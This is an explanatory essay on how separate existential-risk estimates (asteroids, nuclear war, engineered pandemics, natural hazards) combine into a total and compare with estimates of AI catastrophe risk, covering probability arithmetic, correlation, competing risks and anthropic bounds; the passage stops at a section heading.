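# Adding up small existential risks and comparing the total with estimates for AI

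## What is being added up, and what is it compared with?

Researchers who study threats to human survival usually estimate a separate probability for each one. The best-known estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He puts it at about one in a million for asteroids and comets, one in a thousand for nuclear war, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in ten for artificial intelligence whose goals diverge from ours. The AI estimate is the largest and the most disputed.

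A dozen sources that each carry a risk between one in a million and a few percent per century could together match 10 percent, depending on where in that range they fall. A dozen risks of one in a thousand come to little more than 1 percent, while a dozen of one in a hundred come to more than 11 percent. But the sum is meaningful only if the figures describe the same outcome over the same period, and published figures often don't.

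Lists of this kind are about thirty years old. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70 percent. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked the ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly end, roughly by likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference were surveyed for their estimates of the risk from each source, and Ord published a table of his own estimates in 2020. Aird (2020) gathered most of these figures in a public database and warned that they are probably not very independent, since many of the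 estimators had read or talked to one another.

### Which catastrophe?

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers extinction and any other outcome that would permanently and drastically limit what Earth-originating intelligent life could become. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition based on extinction alone would be too narrow. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced technology never returning. An oppressive regime might take permanent control of the whole world. People would still exist in both cases, but the loss could be nearly as bad as extinction.

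A global catastrophe is much less severe than an existential catastrophe. It kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10 percent, but does not wipe it out.

A nuclear war that killed a billion people, about 12 percent of the little over eight billion now alive, would be a global catastrophe but nowhere near extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even billions of deaths fall short of extinction if some humans survive. With the same death toll, the war would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never regained an advanced civilisation, but not if they rebuilt, even over several centuries.

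Nobody living through the aftermath could be sure which of these had happened. Greaves considers two ways to define the catastrophe given this uncertainty. If it is defined by the value that humanity's future actually loses, it will remain unclear for a very long time whether the war counts. If it is defined by the drop in expected value, the war counts as soon as it ruins the prospects for a good future, even if a lucky recovery follows.

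The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament avoided the problem by defining catastrophe and extinction in numbers of people. The tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-run questions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humans die within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These definitions are clear, but they give odd results in some cases. According to *The extinction tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably no event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. The billion-death war would not count either if a third of the victims starved in the sixth year.

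Which risk ranks higher can depend on the outcome being forecast. In Hadshar's account of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. For extinction, the same group gave nuclear weapons 0.074 percent and AI 0.38 percent. They therefore rated a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from nuclear weapons only about a fifth as likely as extinction from AI. Neither measure captures a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery that leaves millions alive, so the tournament's extinction figures are narrower than Ord's.

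### Degrees of belief and frequencies

Scientists can estimate a real frequency for some hazards. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, worked out how often an asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth. They simulated five million objects based on a model of the real population, followed their orbits for 150 years, and found three collisions, a rate of 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that rate by an estimated 22,800 real objects of that size gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years.

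The estimate rests on only three hits. One more or one fewer would have changed it to 12 or 6 per 100,000 years, and the earlier estimates that the team lists range from 1 to 50. Still, everyone in that dispute knows that more simulations and more telescope time would settle it.

Bigger objects hit Earth much less often. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) puts the annual chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at about one in a hundred million, which is one divided by the average number of years between such impacts. That makes the chance over a century about one in a million, which is also Ord's figure for asteroids and comets.

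Engineered pandemics that wipe out humanity and AI takeovers have never happened, so they have no average interval. A probability for an event like these is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 10 percent probability expects it as much as drawing the only black ball from an urn of ten. A century without a catastrophe would not show that the 10 percent was wrong, just as drawing a white ball would not show that the urn held no black one.

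Bostrom's example is the first atomic bomb test. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, so no number of tests would have done it. Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans made, because the people who ran it could not rule out the disaster given what they knew. A degree of belief can fall to nearly zero when people learn more, even if nothing else changes.

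The two kinds of probability are not completely separate, even for asteroids. Boslough compares sky surveys to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't change whether a car is coming. Surveys likewise don't change whether a given asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century, but they have lowered our assessment of the danger from large impacts, perhaps tenfold. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires judging how much harm an impact would do. Nugent and colleagues note that an object of 140 to 200 metres that comes down over the ocean might kill nobody. For very large impacts, researchers have almost no data on the global effects. An asteroid entry in a list of existential risks therefore starts from a frequency and adds judgement, while the entry for AI is almost entirely judgement.

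Both kinds of probability obey the same arithmetic, so they can be added. But the accuracy of the total depends mostly on its largest terms, which here are degrees of belief. Ord asks readers to treat his numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude. If his one-in-thirty figure for engineered pandemics is three times too high, correcting it lowers the total by more than two percentage points, whereas his figure for all natural disasters combined is 0.01 percentage points.

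### Years, centuries and deadlines

Estimates also cover different periods. The usual way to convert them starts from the hazard rate *h*, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through one year is about 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *t* years is that number multiplied by itself *t* times, which is very close to exp(−*ht*) when *h* is small. The chance that the catastrophe happens at some point within *t* years is therefore

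1 − exp(−*ht*).

If *h* is 1 in 100,000 per year, then over a century *ht* is 0.001 and the formula gives 0.09995 percent. Multiplying the yearly rate by the number of years gives almost the same answer, 0.1 percent, but this shortcut becomes less accurate over longer periods. For 10,000 years it gives 10 percent where the formula gives 9.5 percent, and for 100,000 years it gives 100 percent where the formula gives 63 percent.

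The formula can also be inverted, so that a probability *p* over *t* years implies a rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*. Aird used this kind of conversion to express totals per century. Leslie's 30 percent chance of extinction over five centuries becomes 6.89 percent (dividing by five would give 6), and Rees's 50 percent over 97 years becomes 51 percent. Both figures now cover the same length of time, but Leslie was estimating extinction and Rees the end of present civilisation, and no formula converts one into the other.

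Estimates for AI are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. Hadshar lists several, with a note that they are not directly comparable: 5 percent by 2070 from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, 0.38 percent by 2100 from the superforecasters, and 10 percent by 2120 from Ord. Carlsmith's figure covers roughly fifty years. At a constant hazard rate, it becomes 9.75 percent over a hundred years, which almost matches Ord's. But if most of the danger falls in the few decades when AI systems first overtake people, someone who says 5 percent by 2070 might say only 6 percent by 2120, well below Ord's figure. We cannot tell from the published number alone which reading is right.

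The tournament's forecasts show how much this matters, because participants gave figures for three dates. The table converts the superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction into yearly rates for the periods between those dates. The rates are approximate because each median comes from a separate question.

| Source of extinction | 2022 to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
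| AI | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
| Natural disasters | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

For natural disasters, the rate barely changes, as one would expect, so the constant-rate formula works well. For AI, the rate rises more than five hundredfold. Extending the 2030 figure for AI to 2100 at a constant rate would give about 0.001 percent, but the same forecasters estimated 0.38 percent. Sienicki and Sienicki state the general rule that estimates with different horizons or endpoints cannot go straight into one calculation. A fair comparison needs either a common deadline or an explicit assumption about how the risk changes from year to year.

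### Four groups of sources

The risks fall into four groups: natural risks, human-made risks other than AI, AI, and any risks not listed.

The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* lists Ord's natural risks as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and stellar explosions. Natural pandemics are harder to classify because the pathogen comes from nature but, as Bostrom pointed out, travel, the food trade and city life help a new disease to spread. Aird groups them with the biological risks instead of the natural ones. The choice has little effect on the total, since Ord puts the risk from them at only about one in ten thousand.

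The human-made group includes nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and nanotechnology. AI has its own group because the total for the other risks is compared with the estimate for AI. "AI risk" can mean more than one thing, however. Ord's one-in-ten estimate is for unaligned AI, and it is unclear whether a pandemic that someone designs with an AI system's help belongs with AI or with engineered pandemics.

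The non-AI total can also include dangers that nobody has listed. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in the 2002 ranking, arguing that it would be foolish to feel sure we had already thought of every serious danger, and placed it above asteroids, natural disease and particle physics accidents. Ord's estimate for "other anthropogenic risks", a category that includes nanotechnology, is about one in fifty, twenty times the estimate for nuclear war. Whether the non-AI total comes near 10 percent therefore depends a good deal on how much probability one gives to dangers that nobody has yet described.

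## How do small separate risks combine into a total?

Even if every entry on a list of risks refers to the same outcome over the same century, adding the entries gives a total that is slightly too high, because the sum counts some possible futures twice. The exact calculation uses the chances of survival instead.

### Independent risks

If a catastrophe has probability *p*₁, humanity has a 1 − *p*₁ chance of escaping it. Two risks are independent if learning that one has or has not struck leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The chance of escaping both is then (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), and every further risk multiplies in another factor. The total risk is the chance of failing to escape them all:

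1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For two risks this works out to *p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂. The last term is the chance that both catastrophes happen, which the plain sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ counts twice. If both risks are small, this correction is tiny. For example, two risks of one in a thousand add up to two in a thousand, and the correction is one in a million.

Longer lists contain more pairs, so the total correction grows. A hundred risks of one in a thousand add up to 10 percent, but the formula gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. A hundred risks make 4,950 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of striking together, which accounts for nearly all of the difference of half a percentage point. It takes 106 such risks to reach a combined 10 percent, since 105 give 9.97 percent.

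| Size of each risk | Number that add up to 10 percent | Number needed if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 106 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,054 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 105,361 |

Published lists of existential risks usually have around ten entries, so their total can reach 10 percent only if at least one entry is 1 percent or more. Adding risks as small as the one from asteroids would not noticeably change the total, however many a person could plausibly name.

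How much the sum overstates the total risk depends mainly on how large the sum is. If independent risks add up to *S*, the total lies between 1 − exp(−*S*) and *S*, and it is closest to the lower figure when the sum is made up of many small risks. For a sum of 10 percent, the range is 9.5 to 10 percent. For a sum of 50 percent, the total could be as low as 39 percent, and many small risks that add up to 100 percent give a total of about 63 percent. The formula 1 − exp(−*S*) also converts a constant yearly hazard rate into a risk per century, because a century at a constant rate amounts to many small independent risks.

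The formula can also give a very high total risk if the inputs are pessimistic. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) asked what fraction of civilisations survive their early threats and spread to other planets. In their main model, a civilisation faces *N* independent threats, and for each one they treat every survival rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The average survival rate for each threat is therefore one half, so the chance of surviving all of them is 1/2ᴺ, or 1 in 32 for five threats and about 1 in 1,000 for ten.

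The result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, or prior. Treating every survival rate as equally likely amounts to giving each threat even odds of ending a civilisation. If each threat had a one-in-a-thousand chance instead, ten of them would leave a 99 percent chance of survival. Gerig and colleagues defend the uniform prior as a reflection of our ignorance, but we know more about some threats than others, and we have a good idea of the rate for asteroids.

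They then adjust for the fact that we live early in our civilisation's history. If long-lived civilisations were common, most people would live in one, and few would live as early in its history as we do. The adjustment lowers the odds of survival further, and again the amount depends heavily on the prior. They try two priors for the unknown number of threats, both with a mean of about three, and assume that half of all civilisations survive each threat. The chance of survival is about 2 percent under one prior and 4 in a million under the other.

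### Overlapping risks

There is little reason to think the risks are exactly independent, though it is convenient to assume so. The total depends on how often the catastrophes coincide. If two risks are 10 percent each, each catastrophe strikes in ten out of a hundred equally likely futures. If both always strike in the same ten futures, the total risk is 10 percent. If they never strike in the same future, the total is 20 percent. If the risks are independent, they coincide in one future, and the total is 19 percent.

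The same reasoning sets limits on the total for any list of risks, however they depend on one another. The total is at least the largest single risk, because every future in which that catastrophe happens is lost. It is at most the sum of the risks (or 100 percent, if the sum is higher), because adding the risks counts every lost future at least once.

| How the catastrophes fall | Two risks of 10 percent | A hundred risks of 1 in 1,000 |
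|---|---|---|
| Always in the same futures | 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Independently | 19 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Never in the same future | 20 percent | 10 percent |

In the column for a hundred small risks, moving from independence to complete exclusion raises the total by only half a percentage point, while moving to complete overlap lowers it by a factor of nearly a hundred. So if someone has estimated each probability correctly and the total assuming independence is still well below 10 percent, no pattern of dependence can raise it to 10 percent. But a total that reaches 10 percent may be much too high if the risks tend to occur in the same futures.

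Positive correlation lowers the total when each separate probability stays fixed, which surprises many people. Correlated risks are worse in one sense, because several disasters are more likely to happen in the same century. But humanity can only be lost once, so a second catastrophe in an already doomed future adds nothing to the total. Since the overall probability of that catastrophe is fixed, it must happen less often in other futures, and more of those are then safe.

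A shared cause can produce this kind of correlation. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that international cooperation breaks down this century. If it does, each of a hundred risks rises to 1 in 100, and if it doesn't, they all fall to zero. Each risk taken alone is still 1 in 1,000. But the total is now 6.3 percent, compared with 9.5 percent if the risks were independent, because catastrophes happen only in the tenth of futures where cooperation breaks down, and some of those futures contain several.

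Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of existential risks. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, critical reading notes on Ord's book, questions whether this is justified and whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. The notes also describe a check that doesn't require estimating them, which is to work out the answer assuming the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and compare the results. With Ord's figures, full correlation would lower the non-AI total to about one in thirty, the risk from engineered pandemics alone.

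### When one disaster makes another more likely

The limits above apply to each risk's true overall probability, but an estimate may leave something out if its author studied one hazard and assumed the rest of the world would carry on as normal.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great-power war has a 10 percent chance of happening this century and that humanity would survive it. Engineered pandemics carry a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe if there is no war, and a 5 percent chance if there is one, because weapons programmes would be running and public health systems would be in ruins. The overall risk from engineered pandemics is then 0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 5 percent, or 1.4 percent. A specialist who considers only the peaceful century would estimate 1 percent and miss more than a quarter of the risk.

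This is an interaction, in which one event changes the probability of another. Correlation is a broader term for any tendency of two events to occur together, whether or not one causes the other. A link between two risks can make their sum too high or too low, depending on what the separate estimates include. If the pandemic entry is 1.4 percent, it already allows for the war, and any overlap with other catastrophes makes the sum too high. If the entry is 1 percent, the sum leaves out part of the danger and may fall below the true total.

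Humanity must also survive the first event, at least for a while, for that event to raise the risk of a second. An asteroid that causes extinction can't make a pandemic more likely. The important interactions are therefore those in which a war, an economic collapse or a global catastrophe raises the risk of an existential catastrophe, and a list of only existential catastrophes can easily miss them.

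Research on ordinary hazards gives plenty of reason to expect links between risks. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, points out that risk assessment usually takes one hazard at a time, although hazards often act together. For example, a tsunami can damage a nuclear power station, and dry weather, built-up fuel, forest management and a source of ignition can combine to cause a wildfire. Wiener quotes Kappes and colleagues (2012), who concluded that multi-hazard analyses "are not just the sum of single-hazard risk examinations."

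The joint effect of several risks can be larger or smaller than their sum, and it can also come from people's response to a disaster. Wiener gives the example of Covid-19 shutdowns, which risked causing depression and hunger but also reduced air pollution. Precautions against one existential risk could likewise raise or lower others.

Wildfires happen every year, so researchers can study how their causes combine, but Wiener notes that existential catastrophes would be too rare for regulators or the public to learn from. Evidence from ordinary disasters supports the idea that single-hazard estimates can miss some of the risk, but it doesn't show how much they would miss for existential risk.

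### Risk factors

Ord addresses the problem by asking how the total would change if some condition disappeared. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe is called a risk factor, and one that lowers it is called a security factor. A risk factor doesn't have to be able to destroy humanity by itself.

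Great-power war is Ord's main example. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he guessed that guaranteeing no such war for the next century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, great-power war would contribute about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. That is more than sixteen times his estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe.

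Ord gives climate change about a one-in-a-thousand chance of directly causing an existential catastrophe this century, mostly to allow for mechanisms nobody has thought of. He puts its contribution as a risk factor at very roughly 0.1 to 1 percent. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it strains relations within and between countries, which uses up some of their capacity to deal with other problems. It might also leave people more vulnerable to pandemics.

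These contributions should not be listed as separate risks. The one-in-sixty contribution from great-power war overlaps with the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI, because a war could lead to existential catastrophe in several ways, including through these. If the estimates for these risks already include the chance of war, adding the one in sixty would count the same catastrophes twice. It would add risk missing from the total only if the people who made the other estimates had assumed peace.

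Risk factors also overlap. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a great-power war and an economic collapse. Removing either one would prevent the catastrophe, so its full probability is counted under both factors, and their contributions can add up to more than the total risk. Ord told 80,000 Hours that once you have eliminated one factor, eliminating a second may reduce the risk by less than the amount estimated for that factor alone.

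The concept of a risk factor is hard to test because it is so flexible. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks whether researchers can reliably identify and rank risk factors. Ord's other examples include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order, and he says even the threat of these might cause conflict or panic. Almost any large social problem could fit such a broad description, so the useful information is the estimated size of each factor's effect, though these estimates are guesses.

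### Only one catastrophe can come first

A species that has died out can't die out again. Statisticians speak of competing risks when several causes could bring about the same final event and only the earliest gets the chance. The simplest case assumes that each source has a constant hazard rate. Write *h*ᵢ for the yearly rate of one source and *H* for the rates of all the sources added together. The chance that this source causes the first catastrophe within *t* years is

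(*h*ᵢ/*H*) × (1 − exp(−*Ht*)).

The first factor, *h*ᵢ/*H*, is the chance that a catastrophe came from this source, given that one happened. Because the rates never change, this share is the same in every year and so for the whole period. The second factor is the chance that any catastrophe happens in that period.

If one source of catastrophe has a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year and another has a rate of 1 in 4,000, the larger source makes up four fifths of the combined rate, so it causes four fifths of first catastrophes. Over a century, the chance of a catastrophe from either source is 11.75 percent, of which the larger accounts for 9.4 percentage points and the smaller for 2.35. If each were the only danger, the risks would be 9.5 percent and 2.5 percent.

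A statement such as "the risk from AI is 10 percent" could therefore mean two things. It could be the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe within the century if nothing else did so first, in which case the product formula is the right way to combine it with other independent risks. Or it could be the chance that AI will be the first cause. Only one source can be first, so these outcomes are mutually exclusive and adding their probabilities is correct. Published estimates are often unclear on this point, but at these sizes the difference is only a fraction of a percentage point.

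Timing matters more when one risk is large and arrives early. Suppose that AI carries a 10 percent risk, all of it in the next twenty years, while all other risks together come to 10 percent, spread evenly over the century. If they are independent, the total is 19 percent. AI comes first in 9.9 percent of futures and something else does in 9.1 percent, so the difference in timing has little effect. But if the AI risk over those twenty years were 50 percent, something else would come first in only about 5.5 percent of futures. The other dangers would be just as great, but humanity would more often be gone before they arrived.

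### Why a large risk counts for more than its size

People often rank risks by how much each contributes to the total. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* points out that this ranking assumes all existential catastrophes are about equally bad, so only their probabilities matter. The assumption could fail for an outcome with astronomical amounts of suffering, which would be much worse than extinction. Even if the assumption holds, a risk's contribution to the total can differ from its probability.

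Ord discusses how risks combine in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. When the total risk is high, large risks matter more than in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that humanity faces independent risks of 90 percent and 10 percent. Together they leave a 9 percent chance of survival. Removing the smaller risk raises that to 10 percent, a gain of one percentage point. Removing the larger risk raises it to 90 percent, a gain 81 times as large, although that risk is only nine times as probable.

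This is because removing one risk helps only in futures where the other catastrophe doesn't happen. Preventing the smaller catastrophe usually makes no difference, because the larger one strikes anyway. The result changes considerably if the risks are not independent. If the smaller catastrophe struck only in futures where the larger one did too, removing it would achieve nothing. If the two could never both happen, removing either would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by exactly that risk's probability, and the ratio between the gains would be nine to one.

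When risks are independent, the gain from removing one is proportional to its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. Removing a 10 percent risk therefore does 111 times as much good as removing a 0.1 percent risk, although it is only 100 times as probable. For small risks, odds and probabilities are nearly the same.

Most people do not seem to see this without help. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to play the director of an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Each task described three independent risks and gave the participant $100 million to divide among them. For each risk, the participant saw the chance of disaster and how far spending the whole budget on that risk would reduce it. The aim was to maximise the chance of escaping all three disasters.

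The chances of surviving separate disasters multiply, so a dollar does the most good where it produces the largest proportional increase in the chance of survival. Raising the chance of surviving one disaster from 4 to 9 percent more than doubles the overall chance of survival. Raising another from 40 to 80 percent only doubles it, although that increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

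Elga and colleagues divide each risk's current chance of survival by the amount the full budget would add to it, and they call the result the "complacency" that the risk deserves. The money should go first to the risk with the lowest value. Spending raises that value, and once it matches the next-lowest, the two risks should share the remaining money. For example, if the full budget would add 30 percentage points to the chance of surviving either of two risks, and those chances start at 30 and 45 percent, the best split is 75 percent of the money to the first and 25 percent to the second. Both survival chances then end at 52.5 percent.

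The analysis covered 2,072 people from the United States who passed an attention check. Each participant did six of 120 tasks. On average, people spread the money more evenly than they should have. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but they paid too little attention to how likely each disaster was. In a model fitted to their choices, the weight on the baseline chance of survival was about a quarter of what the best strategy required, and the weight on how much money could achieve was about four fifths.

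A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster. One group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which is nearly the answer to the problem. This group chose no better than the others, and 59 percent of its members failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so that they do not have to compare individual projects.

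All the participants were members of the public, so we don't know whether officials or specialists would do better. The risks in the tasks were also very large. The researchers drew baseline survival chances from the range from 1 to 99 percent, and in one of their examples three disasters have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which leaves less than a 0.1 percent chance of escaping all three.

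A commenter on the EA Forum objected that real existential risks are much lower than that. If every risk is at most about 10 percent, the gains from small reductions nearly add up, and it is reasonable to compare projects by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar. Elga agreed that the effect is modest in that case, and noted that Ord says the same of risks near zero. If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small reduction in the first does 10 percent more good than an equal reduction in the second. If the chances are 80 and 99 percent, it does about 24 percent more good.

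How much the multiplication matters therefore depends on the estimate of AI risk. If AI risk is 10 percent, cutting it by one percentage point lowers the total about a tenth more than the same cut in a very small risk. If AI risk is 50 percent, the cut lowers the total about twice as much, and a set of independent non-AI risks with a combined probability of 10 percent would add only five points to the total.

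## How tightly does humanity's survival bound the natural risks?

Combining risks usually requires a separate probability for each one. We can estimate a limit on the total natural risk without them, because our species has already survived about 2,000 centuries of it. If nature posed a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. The natural risk per century is therefore almost certainly much lower than 1 percent, provided that it hasn't risen. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this argument in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*.

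### From survival to a bound

The calculation assumes a constant hazard rate, μ, for human extinction from all natural causes together. Fossil studies of many groups of species suggest that a constant rate is a good approximation. The chance of surviving *t* years is then exp(−μ*t*). We know roughly how long humans have survived, so we can work out which values of μ make that record plausible.

Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, and the team starts with a survival time of *t* = 200,000 years. Its baseline is an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million per year, at which the chance of surviving that long is 99.8 percent. At a rate of 1.2 in 100,000 the chance is about a tenth of the baseline chance, and at 6.9 in 100,000 it is about a millionth. These ratios are called relative likelihoods. Because the baseline chance is so close to 1, the rate with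 relative likelihood *r* is approximately −ln(*r*)/*t*. For *r* = 0.1, that is 2.303 divided by 200,000, or about 1.2 in 100,000 per year.

The table converts the team's annual bounds into risks per century.

| Survival record | Relative likelihood 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 0.12 percent | 0.23 percent | 0.69 percent |
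| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 0.073 percent | 0.15 percent | 0.44 percent |
| 588,000 years (split from the Neanderthals) | 0.039 percent | 0.078 percent | 0.24 percent |
| 2 million years (origin of the genus *Homo*) | 0.012 percent | 0.023 percent | 0.069 percent |

A relative likelihood of one in a million measures how far the evidence should shift our opinion, not the probability that the rate is so high. Someone who first thought the high rate and the baseline equally plausible should end up a million to one against the high rate. The 1-in-10 column is much weaker, since it shifts even odds to only ten to one. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that this is not a full Bayesian analysis, which would also include starting opinions. Someone strongly convinced of a high rate beforehand could still believe in it afterwards.

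Ord gave a rounder figure in the interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that the record points to a risk of less than 1 in 2,000 per century. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, humanity would have had a 37 percent chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, and at twice that risk, a 14 percent chance. Both chances are too high for survival alone to rule out either level of risk.

The two-million-year record tightens every bound tenfold, but using it means treating early *Homo* as equivalent to us. Several human species once lived at the same time, so the genus could survive the loss of one. Today there is only one, though it is more numerous and widespread than any before it. The 200,000-year record needs fewer assumptions, which is a reason to prefer it for a safe upper bound.

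The method covers all natural causes at once, because extinction from an asteroid, an eruption or something nobody has yet thought of would equally have ended humanity's record of survival. The hazards don't have to be listed or added up, and correlations between them don't matter. Even the loosest bound in the table, 0.69 percent per century, is about a fourteenth of Ord's 10 percent for AI. The actual natural risk could be far lower, since the figure is only an upper bound.

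### Only survivors can look back

This reasoning may be biased, because any species that examines its past will find that it survived, however dangerous its surroundings were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers.

The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, its members will always find that their planet has gone that long without a sterilising disaster, even if such disasters typically strike every thousand years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), they avoided this problem by looking at when planets form. If sterilising events were common, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that had formed early. Earth formed late, about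 nine billion years after the big bang, which suggests that such events hit a habitable planet at most about once per billion years, or 1 in ten million per century. This limit applies only to events that sterilise whole planets, and a much smaller disaster would be enough to kill off humans.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall test how much the problem affects their bound. They suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, a further step such as language, writing or science has to happen before anyone can study the record. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate, given that humanity survived until that step. In their four models, the step happens by chance at a constant rate, happens by chance at a rate that rises as the population grows, requires several chance events in sequence, or takes a fixed number of years.

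If the rate is constant, the correction is small. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the likelihood only increases from exp(−μ*t*) to (1 + μ*t*)exp(−μ*t*). The 1-in-10 bound rises from 0.12 to 0.19 percent per century, and the one-in-a-million bound from 0.69 to 0.83 percent.

Suppose that humans typically die out after 1,000 years, while the step takes a million years on average. Very few human species would ever reach it, and those that did would have taken only about 1,000 years. Their scientists would look back on a short history, so our long history is still good evidence that the extinction rate is low.

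That reasoning fails if the step takes a fixed time τ, because then nobody can complete it early. The likelihood becomes exp(−μ(*t* − τ)), so only the years since the step count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, the remaining 5,000 give a 1-in-10 bound of about 4.5 percent per century. If τ is the full 200,000, the record gives no bound. The models with a rising rate or several steps behave almost the same way when their settings make early success almost impossible.

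Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such settings implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humans might have been that lucky should also accept that they might instead have been lucky enough to develop science early. The models with a rising rate or several steps overturn the loosest bound only if they give early humans less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching the step within 10,000 years.

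The team also cites archaeological evidence that symbolic art and more advanced blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while traces of similar behaviour in parts of Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that the timing of cultural change could vary by more than 100,000 years, though art is a very different kind of evidence from fossil dating.

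Climate may have limited when science could develop. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, notes that the warm period that began about 10,000 years ago may have been crucial for civilisation. Our species has lived through only one other warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago. If science needs a warm period, humans have had only two chances to develop it, although the first came long before the present.

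Thomas argues that there is no bias to correct. The corrected likelihood is conditional on humanity having survived until it could do science, so only the rest of the record counts as evidence. But surviving that long is also evidence of a low extinction rate and shouldn't be set aside. The full evidence is that humans are still here and have already reached the step. Its likelihood is exp(−μ*t*) multiplied by the chance of reaching the step by now, given survival. That second factor is the same for every extinction rate, so it drops out of the comparison. The original bounds then stand, even if the step takes a fixed time.

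Thomas imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and was never in danger from anything that happened here. The Martian would take the long human record at face value. A human scientist with the same information has no extra evidence about the extinction rate, so they should reach the same conclusion.

An example from Ćirković and colleagues shows where the two sides differ. Suppose each period has an even chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will typically find eruptions in only 1 in 11 periods, so the true chance is 5.5 times what they observe. Thomas accepts the calculation but not the lesson usually drawn from it. If the chance really were one half, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of lasting even 100 periods, so people who find eruptions in 1 in 11 periods over a long record should conclude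 that the chance is about 1 in 11.

Thomas's argument depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances if their own existence depended on the outcome, and philosophers disagree about that. The dispute matters little for the bound on natural risks, though, unless science could hardly have arrived sooner than it did.

### Other species and individual hazards

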